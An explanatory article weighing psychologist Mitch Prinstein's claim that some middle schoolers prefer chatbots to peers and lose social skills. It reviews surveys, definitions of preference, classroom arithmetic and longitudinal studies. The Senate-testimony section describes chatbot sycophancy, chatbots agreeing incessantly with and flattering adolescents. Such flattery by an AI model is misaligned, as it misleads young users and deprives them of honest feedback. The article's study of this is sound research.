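# Middle schoolers who prefer chatbots to peers, and the argument that they lose social skills

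## What Prinstein said and what the UNC survey asked

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Children use chatbots for homework and to look things up, and some also talk to them for company. Developmental psychologists, who study how minds and behavior change with age, have begun to ask how talking to chatbots for company affects children who are still learning to get along with other people. Much of their concern is about early adolescence, roughly ages 10 to 14, which includes the US middle school years (usually grades 6 to 8).

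In September 2026 Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), said that two to four children in each classroom prefer chatbots to their peers. He argued that early adolescents who replace peers with chatbots miss out on learning social skills they need for life. His remarks drew on a UNC survey of middle schoolers.

Prinstein's remark combines a count of the middle schoolers who say they prefer a chatbot with a prediction about what sort of adults they will become. A survey can establish only the count, so Prinstein has to base the prediction on theory and older research about peers.

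A search found no transcript of the remark and no paper, preprint, news report or university page with the survey's results, though UNC may have published them. The number of pupils who answered, their grades and schools, the survey dates and the wording of the questions are therefore unconfirmed. The share who use chatbots for companionship and any links between that use and loneliness, anxiety or depression are also unconfirmed.

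This leaves it unclear how the figure of two to four children per classroom was produced. The researchers may have surveyed whole classes and counted the children in each. Prinstein may instead have converted a percentage of all respondents into children per classroom so that parents and teachers could picture it. Or the figure could be a rough estimate based partly on the survey. Conversion seems most likely, since surveys normally yield percentages and "per classroom" is the kind of unit people use in a talk, but that is only an inference from the form of the number. Two to four children are 8 to 16 percent of a class of 25, or 7 to 13 percent of a class of 30.

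"In each classroom" also has to mean an average. Suppose that 12 percent of middle schoolers prefer chatbots, the middle of the range for a class of 25, and that they are assigned to classes at random. By the binomial formula, about 65 percent of classes would have two to four such children, about 18 percent would have none or one, and about 17 percent would have five or more. Real classes would vary more if friends pick up the habit from one another, or if it is more common in some schools than in others. Prinstein's claim can therefore be right even if a particular teacher knows of no such child, or of six.

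### General chatbots, AI companions and companionship use

Some chatbots are general assistants, which people use for almost anything. Others are AI companions, which a company has built or a user has set up to act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a study of how adolescents use and react to Snapchat's My AI chatbot, uses a related term, "social AI", for systems designed mainly to meet social needs. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at UNC, cites a study in which 41 percent of the top social AI products that children use were marketed for companionship. In Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth*, she explains that "companionship" can cover a simulated friend, therapist, romantic partner or even sexual partner.

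However, a child can also get company from a general assistant, which will talk about a bad day at school and can be convincing. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* describes an online game with 1.5 million players in which 40 percent took a chatbot for a human. Prinstein's argument therefore depends on how the child uses a chatbot, whatever the product. Companionship use means talking to any chatbot for company, friendship or emotional support. A pupil who tells ChatGPT about a quarrel at lunch to feel better is using it for companionship, but one who asks it to explain fractions is not.

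In UNC-Chapel Hill's *Psychology researcher talks about teens and generative AI*, Maheux says she suspects that young people who feel lonely at school and turn to a chatbot for friendship or romance fare worse than those who use one to learn new skills or explore a subject. Similarly, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the research, describes a study of Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using chatbots for companionship but not with using them for learning. If the same held for middle schoolers, a survey that asked only whether they use chatbots would miss an important difference.

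Preferring a chatbot means choosing it over peers, or liking it more, for some purpose. A girl might take an embarrassing question to a chatbot and everything else to her classmates. Her preference alone does not show that she spends less time with them.

### Prinstein and the Winston Center

Prinstein, who holds a chair in psychology and neuroscience at UNC, studies peer relations and popularity. According to Children and Screens' *Social Media, Mental Health, and Adolescent Social Dynamics*, he has examined for more than 25 years how relations with others bear on risky behavior and internalizing symptoms (distress turned inward, such as depression and anxiety). His worry about chatbots comes from this work. He has also held senior posts at the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States.

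Prinstein directs the Winston Center on Technology and Brain Development with Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist and psychologist. The center's staff page lists it as the Winston National Center on Technology Use, Brain and Psychological Development. Its researchers study when technology helps or harms adolescents and why the effects differ among them. Most of their early work concerned phones and social media. In late 2022 the team had results from a study that linked habitual checking of social media with changes in teenagers' brain development. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Winston Center tackles crisis of teens and screens* describes it as the first study to find this link.

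Prinstein described a study of sixth graders' phone use in an NC Child interview, *Youth Mental Health Deep Dive*. The children picked up their phones about 100 times a day on average, and some as many as 400 times. They used their devices for around eight and a half hours a day. The researchers then followed them over time to see whether the number of pickups changed how their brains grew, and Prinstein said the data showed that it did. That is a strong claim, because a child's temperament could drive both the checking and the pattern of brain growth, and following children over time does not rule that out.

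The Center's researchers turned to artificial intelligence more recently. Telzer has found children as young as 8 using generative AI, which produces text and images and powers today's chatbots. She has also found teenagers using it for companionship and to explore their sexuality, CBS News reported. In pilot data from Maheux's team, 20 percent of children aged 10 to 12 and 42 percent of those aged 13 and 14 used generative AI. Maheux thinks the true shares are higher, because the data covered only personal mobile devices, not computers or shared devices. Both figures count any use, including homework, so they give only a loose upper limit on how many children could prefer a chatbot to their peers. Her team was also preparing a study that would follow children over time to see how the effects of digital risks vary from child to child.

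Hopelab, an organization concerned with young people's mental health, commissioned Maheux and her UNC colleagues Kaitlyn Burnell and Anthony Vaccaro to map the research on adolescents and AI. They surveyed 100 researchers and professionals, interviewed 15 experts, and reviewed all 82 peer-reviewed studies of adolescent AI use published between 2020 and 2025. Most of the developmental research dealt with education, for instance whether AI helps or hurts pupils' writing. Fewer than 15 percent of the studies addressed mental health, and fewer still looked at companionship or social development. None examined effects on the developing brain. The reviewers described the field as "in its earliest stages". Prinstein's own Center therefore found very little research that directly tests his argument.

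### The argument before the Senate in 2025

Prinstein had made the argument a year before he cited a figure for it. In September 2025 he testified at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on the harm of AI chatbots, and three senators then sent him written questions. *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein* (Prinstein, 2025), which contains his replies, repeats a line from the testimony that an hour an adolescent spends talking to a chatbot is "an hour they are not developing social skills with other humans". Social skills are learned abilities for dealing with others, such as reading cues, taking turns, settling a conflict and repairing a friendship. The line is about time and assumes displacement, in which chatbot use takes the place of interaction with peers that would otherwise have happened.

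Prinstein also argues that time with a chatbot is a poor substitute for time with peers because of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user and flatter them. He told Senator Cory Booker that adolescents have a heightened craving for social rewards, and that a program that agrees incessantly feeds this craving. The result is a "frictionless" relationship. In his view, children develop empathy, compromise and resilience by getting through minor conflicts and disagreements, which a companion that never disagrees doesn't offer. He regards constant agreement as the core mechanic of the product, which parents cannot simply switch off, and he made several proposals for regulating how companies design chatbots on that basis.

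When Senator Adam Schiff asked what parents should watch for, Prinstein first listed withdrawal from family and friends, which might show as less time with friends, a loss of interest in social hobbies or a consistent preference for a device over people. He singled out the child who retreats to an agreeable chatbot after an ordinary setback such as a disagreement with a friend. In his argument, a child who goes to the chatbot for comfort after a falling-out does not practice making up, which makes the next falling-out harder to handle and the chatbot more attractive. Parents might later notice trouble with empathy, compromise or settling conflicts in the child's other relationships. The child's loneliness or distress might also grow despite heavy chatbot use, or because of it.

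Schiff also asked what to expect when heavy users grow up. Prinstein expected their social competence to be stunted, which could make it hard for them to form stable romantic partnerships, manage relationships at work and raise children. He added that because good peer relationships protect mental health, these adults may also be at higher risk of loneliness, anxiety and depression throughout their lives.

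Prinstein offered two kinds of evidence. First, research links social success with peers in adolescence to better outcomes in adult work, relationships and physical health, and to a longer life. That research did not examine chatbots. Second, studies of adolescents consistently find that using AI for companionship is associated with greater loneliness and worse mental health. Such an association can come from a cross-sectional study, which measures everyone once and so can show that lonelier children use chatbots more for company, but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

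Longitudinal studies measure the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see which change came first. Few exist on adolescents and AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. Dependence is narrower than companionship use, and one study does not settle the order of events, but it shows why that order matters when interpreting a one-time survey of middle schoolers.

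Prinstein told Schiff that only independent longitudinal research on varied groups of children and adolescents could turn "theory-based predictions" into hard evidence. To Senator Chris Coons he described studies that would measure how prolonged chatbot use in adolescence affects real-world social competence, and how it affects loneliness, anxiety and depression in adulthood. He also proposed an experiment in which adolescents would work through a disagreement with either a person or an agreeable chatbot, and researchers would compare how well they solved problems and managed their emotions. Researchers would also need data that only the companies hold, such as anonymized conversations, which they could link to surveys or health records with users' consent.

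Here Prinstein treats the harm as likely but not yet proven. He is firmer in other passages. In his warning to parents, he states as fact that an hour with a chatbot is an hour lost to social learning.

In September 2026, Prinstein gave a figure for how many children prefer chatbots and tied the loss of social skills to early adolescence in particular. The written answers from a year earlier contain no such estimate, and they refer to adolescents in general, or to childhood and adolescence together. They also treat preference as a warning sign that a parent might notice in one child, whereas in 2026 Prinstein used it to measure how far the problem had spread.

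### The argument in five premises

Prinstein has not set out his case as a formal argument. In the reconstruction below, the first premise is based on the 2026 remark and the rest mostly on the 2025 answers.

1. A noticeable minority of early adolescents, on the order of two to four in a classroom, prefer chatbots to their peers.
2. The preference displaces peers: children who have it spend time with chatbots that they would otherwise have spent with other children.
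3. Early adolescents learn social skills from their peers, in large part by coping with disagreement, rejection and reconciliation.
4. Chatbots do not teach these skills, because they agree too readily and ask for nothing in return.
5. The loss lasts: children who miss this learning in early adolescence do not make it up later, and they carry the deficit into adult friendships, partnerships and work.

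The conclusion is that some children in a typical middle school classroom are on course to reach adulthood with weaker social skills than they would otherwise have had. The figure in premise 1 determines how many children the conclusion covers, but the reasoning about each child would be the same if the figure were one per classroom or eight. Premises 2 to 5 form a chain, so the argument fails if any of them is false. For example, a child who prefers chatbots but sees friends as often as ever has lost no practice with them, and a child who loses a year of practice at 12 but makes it up at 16 has not suffered a lifelong loss.

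Psychologists have studied for decades what children learn from peers and what happens to children whom their peers reject, and that research bears on premises 3 and 5. Only a few recent studies bear on whether children prefer chatbots, whether that preference reduces their time with peers, and whether a chatbot can teach any of the same skills.

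## What it means to prefer a chatbot, and how many children do

Prinstein's figure of two to four children per classroom depends on what counts as preferring a chatbot. One survey of American teenagers can yield either one or six such children in a class of 25, depending on which answer is counted.

### Four meanings of preference

When researchers report that a child prefers a chatbot, the child may have told them any of four things:

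- Liking: the child enjoys or values conversations with a chatbot more than conversations with friends.
- Choice for a purpose: the child takes one kind of matter, such as a secret or a worry, to a chatbot before taking it to a friend.
- Time: the child spends more time with a chatbot than with friends.
- Replacement: the child wants a chatbot instead of friends, and would keep the chatbot if it were possible to have only one of them.

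A child can fit one of these descriptions and none of the others. For example, a 12-year-old boy might ask ChatGPT about a rash somewhere embarrassing and then eat lunch with his usual friends. He has chosen a chatbot for a particular purpose, and a researcher who asked only about personal questions would count him as preferring chatbots. But he has probably lost no practice with his peers, because he would not have talked to them about the rash.

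Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 about whom they would ask first about their health or body. Seventy-three percent chose a trusted adult, 12 percent a chatbot and 8 percent a friend. So for questions like the boy's, a chatbot is mostly an alternative to parents, teachers and school nurses.

A girl whose classmates bully her, and who has nobody to sit with, is harder to classify. She talks to an AI companion every evening, and she can truthfully say that she enjoys this more than being with other children and spends more time on it. Yet she might give it up for one good friend, because preferring a chatbot to the peers she has is different from preferring it to having friends. Her answer to a survey also depends heavily on the wording. If researchers ask her to compare a chatbot with "your friends", she has nobody to compare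 it with, and if they ask about "kids your age", she may think of the ones who bully her.

Children like her may make up a good part of any count of those who prefer chatbots. Common Sense Media found that 14 percent of children who often feel lonely would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first, against 3 percent of those who hardly ever or never do. Among AI users, 22 percent of those who find it hard to make friends said they sometimes feel that AI understands them better than most people do, compared with 8 percent of those who don't find it hard at all. Many of these children may be using a chatbot to compensate for loneliness or trouble making friends that it did not cause.

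A boy who likes to write adventure stories with a chatbot that plays a dragon may spend more of his weekend with the chatbot than with his friends, and he may call it more fun. But the chatbot has taken the place of a novel or a video game, and on Monday he may read the best parts of the story to his friends. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, found that 12 percent of American teenagers used AI companions for role-play or imaginative scenarios, compared with 9 percent who used one as a friend or best friend.

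Prinstein's argument depends on the preference changing what children do with their peers. The time and replacement senses of "prefer" come closest to that. Liking matters only if it leads a child to see less of other children. Choosing a chatbot for a purpose matters when doing the same thing with peers would teach the child something about getting along. The boy with the rash doesn't miss the practice that Prinstein has in mind, but a child who takes every quarrel to a chatbot and never back to the friend may miss it, even if the two still spend every afternoon together.

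### The arithmetic of a classroom

If 12 percent of middle schoolers prefer chatbots and chance alone decides who sits in which class, the probability that a class of 25 contains exactly *k* such children is

C(25, *k*) × 0.12^*k* × 0.88^(25 − *k*),

where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* children out of 25. For two, three and four children this gives about 23, 24 and 18 percent, which add up to the 65 percent of classes in Prinstein's range. For no children at all it gives 0.88^25, or about 4 percent. One class in 25 would thus have no such child even if all schools were alike.

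The range "two to four" may reflect uncertainty about the overall share, which could be anywhere from 8 to 16 percent. Or the overall share may be close to 12 percent, and the range may describe how much ordinary classes differ.

Real classes vary more than the formula predicts, partly because friends copy one another. A class where bullying is common will have more children with nobody to talk to. Schools also differ in their rules on phones and in what students can do on school devices. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44 percent of AI users used AI on a school computer or tablet.

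If the share were 6 percent in half of all schools and 18 percent in the other half, the average would still be 12 percent, but only about 45 percent of classes would have two to four such children. About 11 percent would have none, and about 25 percent would have five or more. Some schools try to reduce this clustering by spreading children who struggle socially evenly across classes, but that can't even out differences between schools.

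Middle school teachers usually have several classes. A teacher with five classes of 25 has 125 pupils, and if 12 percent prefer chatbots to peers, that is about 15 pupils. This total is a better number for a teacher to check against experience than the count in one class.

### Surveys that come close to measuring preference

Robb and Mann wrote their report for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families. For the report, the research organization NORC surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. The teenagers compared conversations with AI companions to conversations with real-life friends. Ten percent found the AI conversations more satisfying, 21 percent found them about the same, and 67 percent found them less satisfying. Most of that last group found them much less satisfying.

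This measures liking. The 10 percent would be two or three children in a class of 25. Everyone got the question, including the 28 percent who had never used an AI companion and could only guess. If nobody in that group answered "more satisfying", about 14 percent of users did.

Robb and Mann asked two other questions of the 758 users only. A third of the users had at some point talked to an AI companion instead of a real person about something important or serious. Half of that third had done so only once or twice, while 12 percent of all users did it occasionally and 4 percent frequently. Eighty percent of users spent more time with friends, online or in person, than with AI companions, 13 percent spent about the same amount with each, and 6 percent spent more with AI companions. Since users made up 72 percent of the sample, that 6 percent is about 4 percent of all teenagers, or one child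 in a class of 25.

The survey's publicity mixed up these meanings. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), quoted the organization's founder, James Steyer, on a generation "replacing human connection with machines". It also presented the answer about time as showing that 80 percent "prioritize real friendships". A child may spend most of the day with friends only because they are at school together, so time is weak evidence of priorities in either direction. Michael Robb described the same results more soberly to Alabama Public Radio (2025). He said that teenagers used companions for entertainment and out of curiosity, still spent more time with real friends and found human conversations more satisfying.

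Common Sense Media put the clearest question about choice in its March 2026 survey when it asked children whom they would chat with first about their feelings or personal problems. Of the children, 56 percent chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend, 5 percent a chatbot and 5 percent no one. The sampling error on the chatbot figure is about 1.6 percentage points either way, so even the top of the range is below Prinstein's 8 percent.

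The comparison is slightly unfair to him, though, because adults were among the options. A girl who would go to her mother first may still rank a chatbot above her friends. So at least 5 percent of the children would rather take their feelings to a chatbot than to a friend.

The table gives these answers as shares of all the children in each sample. Robb and Mann asked some of the questions only of users, so those shares are based on the assumption that non-users would have answered no.

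| What the child reported | Meaning of preference | Survey and ages | Share of all children | In a class of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversations are more satisfying than those with friends | Liking | Robb and Mann, 13–17 | 10% | 2 or 3 |
| Has ever chosen AI over a person for something serious | Choice for a purpose | Robb and Mann, 13–17 | 24% | 6 |
| Does so occasionally or frequently | Choice for a purpose | Robb and Mann, 13–17 | 11% | 3 |
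| Would ask a chatbot first about health or body | Choice for a purpose | Common Sense Media, 9–17 | 12% | 3 |
| Would go to a chatbot first about feelings | Choice for a purpose | Common Sense Media, 9–17 | 5% | 1 |
| Spends more time with AI than with friends | Time | Robb and Mann, 13–17 | 4% | 1 |

None of these questions measured replacement. Nobody asked the children whether they would rather have a chatbot than friends.

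Prinstein's 8 to 16 percent fits the figure for liking and some of the figures for choice. If the UNC researchers asked middle schoolers whether they enjoyed talking to a chatbot more than to other children, two to four per class would be an unsurprising result. If they asked about time, it would be at least twice the national figure. If they asked about replacement, it would be more surprising still, since presumably fewer children want a chatbot instead of friends than spend more time with it. The match with liking doesn't show that they asked about liking, because different questions can produce the same percentage.

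UNC's share could also be higher than the national ones because its pupils were younger than most of Robb and Mann's, and because chatbots had spread further by 2026. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Maheux and her UNC colleagues were about to publish a study of middle schoolers in one state. If Prinstein drew on that study, local conditions could also make his figure differ from the national average.

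### Surveys that measured use

Most other recent surveys measured what children do with chatbots, but not whether they prefer them to people. These surveys are still useful because a child is unlikely to prefer a chatbot for company without ever having used one that way.

The Jed Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among young people, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. The students came from 21 schools and school districts that take part in its programs, so they are not a national sample. The foundation's *Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more than one in ten talked to AI for companionship.

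The Jed Foundation's figure for children who use chatbots for company is close to Prinstein's figure for those who *prefer* chatbots. If the Jed Foundation's figure held for middle schoolers and Prinstein's referred to company, nearly every child who used a chatbot for company would have to prefer it to other children, which seems unlikely. Either companionship use is more common among UNC's middle schoolers, or some of the children Prinstein counted prefer chatbots for something other than company.

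*How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) gives one of the higher estimates of companionship use. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues surveyed about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France for the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. They found that 30 percent of the Americans often or almost always used chatbots to socialize, compared with 34 percent of the Brazilians and 13 percent of the French. Among the Americans, 46 percent of boys and 33 percent of girls saw chatbots as a potential friend.

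Only teenagers who had already used a chatbot could take part, which raises all these figures. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 64 percent of American teenagers use chatbots. At that rate, the 30 percent of users who often socialize with chatbots would be about 19 percent of all American teenagers, or nearly five in a class of 25. Pew put the share who use chatbots for emotional support or advice at 12 percent. A teenager who can imagine a chatbot as a friend may still like human friends much better.

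Gallup's results show that most young people who use AI as a companion also have a strong in-person friendship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes Gallup's survey with the Digital Wellness Lab of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and around 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7 percent were all companion users, 26 percent of the sample would have had both, which is nearly four in five of the companion users. In most countries, young people most often gave their AI companionship a medium rating. The survey included nobody of middle school age, and the overlap could be smaller among younger children, because a 12-year-old has had less time to make friends than a 20-year-old.

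*Adolescents' Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support* (Myers, Kouros and colleagues, 2026) has the best direct comparison of middle schoolers with older students. In late 2025, Myers and colleagues surveyed 2,458 students aged 11 to 18 on eight campuses with pupils from varied backgrounds. About three-quarters had used chatbots, and 49.5 percent reported using them for social and emotional support. That percentage may refer to all students or only to chatbot users, in which case it is about 37 percent of the sample. Students in grades 6 to 8 used chatbots for such support more often than those in grades 9 to 12. The Jed Foundation also found that middle schoolers were more likely than high school students to use AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, although high school students used it more overall.

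In Common Sense Media's March survey, by contrast, older children who used AI were more likely to have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The share was 29 percent at ages 9 to 12, 39 percent at ages 13 to 15, and 48 percent at ages 16 and 17.

Part of the conflict may come from the age groups. The youngest group includes children of 9 and 10, who are mostly still in elementary school and lower its figure, while the middle group mixes middle and high school students. The questions also differed, and a child can use a chatbot for distraction when sad without telling it why. Only 53 percent of eligible students completed the survey by Myers and colleagues, which may have skewed the comparison between grades if students interested in chatbots were more likely to respond in some grades than in others. National surveys of teenagers may therefore understate or overstate the preference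 among middle schoolers.

Many younger children have never used a chatbot, so they could not have come to prefer one. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, presents another Common Sense Media survey, published in October, of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of the 9-year-olds. NPR reported that nearly three-quarters had done so by age 13. So if 12 percent of all sixth graders prefer chatbots, the share among sixth graders who use them would be considerably larger.

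### Unclear terms and careless answers

Common Sense Media's March survey found that 58 percent of children aged 9 to 12 had used chatbots, more than the "nearly half" reported in October. Use is unlikely to have fallen much between the surveys. With only a few hundred children in each age group, chance may explain part of the gap, and differences in the questions may explain the rest. Preference is less straightforward to ask about than use, so survey results on it can vary even more.

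"Companion" is the term with the least consistent meaning. Robb and Mann told their respondents that AI companions are "like digital friends or characters", and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. They said that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count. Futurism, however, reported that the survey distinguished companions from general chatbots like ChatGPT. Robb and Mann did exclude homework helpers, yet 46 percent of the teenagers described AI companions as a tool or program. Some may have been thinking of their ordinary use of ChatGPT when they answered. If so, they were comparing real friends with an assistant, which is a different task from comparing them with a simulated friend.

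More than one in ten students in the Jed Foundation's data talked to AI for companionship, but a broader category includes many more. NPR reported from the same project that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and "as companions, or when they are stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed". That wider group includes a 15-year-old who told NPR that he had kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK, though few people would call the chatbot his friend.

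Teenagers who use chatbots for the same purpose can have different reasons. KEYT reported on a Rithm Project study in which 18 percent of young people used AI for personal support, such as venting about a bad day. Among these users, the researchers separated "Social Processors" from "Private Processors", although both groups said they had lots of friends.

News reports can also change the meaning of a survey answer by presenting convenience as preference. The youth charity OnSide surveyed children aged 11 to 18 in England, and nearly 20 percent said they turned to chatbots because it was "easier than talking to a real person". Harrison Dupré presented this as a preference in *A Startling Proportion of Teens Now Prefer Talking to AI*. But a child may find a chatbot easier to talk to and still value talking to a person more, just as many people find it easier to text a friend than to visit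 but would rather visit.

Finally, some children don't answer seriously. A 12-year-old filling in a questionnaire next to his friends may tick that a chatbot is his best friend as a joke. Others click through at random. Such answers inflate rare attitudes most, because most of the children who could give a false answer would be falsely saying yes. If 5 percent of pupils answer a yes-or-no question at random, and 2 percent of the rest truly want a chatbot instead of friends, the survey will show about 4.4 percent, more than double the true share. If the true share is 12 percent, it will show about 13.9 percent, which hardly matters. In Robb and Mann's survey, the 1 percent of users who spent *much* more time with AI than with friends were only about eight teenagers, so a few joke answers could account for a good part of them.

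Embarrassment has the opposite effect and lowers the count. Common Sense Media reached children in March through their parents, and a lonely child with a parent nearby may not admit to confiding in a chatbot. Its quality checks removed only ten completed surveys, two of them because the child had rushed. Speed checks miss children who take their time but give joke answers or hide the truth. Researchers can do better by asking about preference twice in different words, far apart in the questionnaire, and by including an item that almost nobody could truthfully tick. They can then exclude pupils who contradict themselves or tick that item, and see whether the count of children who prefer chatbots changes much.

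## Whether chatbots replace time with peers

Premise 2 holds that chatbots displace peers. To test this, researchers have to work out what a child would have done without the chatbot.

Chatbots may displace time with peers, as when a girl who used to call a friend after school now talks to a chatbot instead. A boy with nobody to call may use one to compensate for a lack of company. If he would otherwise have spent that hour alone, he loses no practice with peers. Chatbots can also help students spend time with peers. A girl who has quarreled with a friend might ask a chatbot how to word an apology and reconcile sooner than she would have on her own.

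The three possibilities should produce different patterns over time. If chatbots displace friends, children see their friends less after they start using one, and more again if they stop. If children use chatbots to compensate for a lack of company, they are short of company beforehand, and the chatbot doesn't change that. If chatbots lead children back to people, they see their friends more afterwards. An experiment could test this by giving chatbots to randomly chosen children and comparing how much time they and the other children then spend with friends.

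### How all three produce the same survey result

Most studies of young people and chatbots are one-time surveys, and most measure loneliness. In a hypothetical school of 100 pupils, 20 start talking to a chatbot for company in September. In May, a researcher finds that half of those 20 pupils (10) are lonely, compared with a fifth of the other 80 (16).

Displacement could have produced this result if the 20 were no lonelier than anyone else in September and six of them became lonely after they stopped seeing their friends. But the result would be the same if 10 of the 20 were lonely from the start, took up the chatbot for that reason, and stayed as lonely as before. It would also be the same if 14 were lonely in September and four of them stopped being lonely after the chatbot helped them work out how to approach a classmate.

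| What happened | Lonely users in September (of 20) | Lonely users in May (of 20) | Lonely non-users, both months (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Compensation | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Return to people | 14 | 10 | 16 |

The researcher who comes only in May sees the same numbers in each case, including the one in which the chatbot did some good.

Loneliness is also a poor measure of time with peers, since a child can feel lonely at a crowded lunch table or be content seeing one friend on Saturdays. So even a study that established whether loneliness or chatbot use came first would provide only indirect evidence about whether chatbots replace that time.

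### Surveys in Ontario and Denmark

In the largest survey of this kind, Kamilla Bonnesen, Tracy Vaillancourt and colleagues surveyed 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 from four Ontario school boards between May 2025 and March 2026. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, about 21 percent had turned to a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. Of those students, 57.7 percent had emotional problems above a clinical threshold, compared with 29.2 percent of the others. The students who had sought this help were also lonelier and felt that they mattered less to other people.

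Students who used AI in this way were about twice as likely to have serious emotional problems, but only 26 percent more likely after the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, the sense of mattering and the use of AI for schoolwork. Adjusting for loneliness would shrink the gap under either of two explanations. One is compensation, in which lonely children, who tend to be distressed, may also seek out chatbots. The other is that chatbots make children lonely and the loneliness then makes them distressed.

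The Ontario question also covered advice about friends, so a pupil who asked a chatbot how to apologize, and then apologized, counts as a user in the same way as one who confided in it every night and told nobody else. Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports that the link with emotional problems did not differ significantly by school level, so middle schoolers do not appear to be an exception. Bonnesen said that the results do not mean AI is causing the problems, and that this kind of use may be a sign that a young person needs more human connection.

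Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt surveyed 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools (Dolan, 2025, *Do chatbots fill a social void?*). In the previous month, 234 of the students had held what they considered friend-like conversations with a chatbot. The researchers read the students' descriptions of these conversations and found that most were practical, such as help with schoolwork. Only 39 students, or 2.4 percent of the sample, had talked to a chatbot socially or for emotional support.

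Those 39 were lonelier and felt less supported than both students who did not use chatbots and students who used them for practical purposes. They tended to start conversations with chatbots when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or wanted to confide in someone. Feeling friendship for the chatbot did not predict how much they used it. Herbener concluded that they were using chatbots to cope with bad feelings and did not see them as friends.

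This fits compensation well. *I am here for you* (2025) likewise found that friend-like chatbots appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. But a student whose friends had drifted away because of the chatbot would also open it when lonely, so the Danish results do not rule out displacement. They also come from very few students, who were in high school rather than middle school.

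### Whether distress or chatbot use comes first

Longitudinal studies can test whether lonelier people later use chatbots more than others who started with the same level of use, and whether heavier users later become lonelier than others who started equally lonely.

In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in spring 2022 and again that autumn to test whether anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, or the reverse. They measured dependence with five statements adapted from smartphone addiction scales, such as having tried and failed to cut down. Pupils whose depression score was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread of scores) higher in spring scored about 0.10 standard deviations higher on AI dependence in autumn. For anxiety, the figure was 0.08. Pupils who scored one standard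 deviation higher on AI dependence in spring scored 0.02 standard deviations higher on both depression and anxiety in autumn, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Huang and colleagues also asked why the pupils used AI. Depressed and anxious pupils became somewhat more likely to use it for company or to escape from problems, and pupils with those motives became more dependent on it. Using AI for entertainment or to look things up did not connect distress to dependence in the same way. One of the statements about escape was "I use AI as a way to escape from family, friends, or other problems". A child who agrees with that may be avoiding friends he already has, so this motive could itself involve replacing some time with friends.

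This study comes closest to Prinstein's age group, but the technology was different. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the researchers counted voice assistants such as Siri and Xiaoai as AI. The questionnaire definition they quote also mentions ChatGPT, which does not fit the date of the first survey. Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary at present, but a voice assistant from 2022 could not hold a long conversation about a falling-out at school. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* concludes that distress precedes AI use more consistently than the reverse, and cites this study as support.

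Research on adults has covered newer chatbots and a longer period. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year, surveying them every four months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the participants' average age was 40 and that between 26 and 30 percent reported using chatbots for social purposes in any one survey.

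Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months, and with a broader measure of social connection. On both measures, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. People who increased their chatbot use also went on to feel more emotionally isolated, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of social connection on the broader measure.

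In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains the difference this way: the sense of being connected to others is more stable, so a few months of chatbot use would hardly change it. That is reasonable, but a single question is also more sensitive to a brief bad period, which could increase both chatbot use and the feeling of isolation. Folk and Dunn called their analyses exploratory and urged caution. Their evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than their evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, because the first finding appears with both measures.

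Compensation does not explain all of their data either. People felt less connected after a breakup, but they did not use chatbots more. Perhaps people turn to their friends after a sudden loss and to a chatbot when they have lacked company for a long time. If so, a sixth grader who has never had a close friend may be more likely to start using a chatbot than one who has just lost a close friend.

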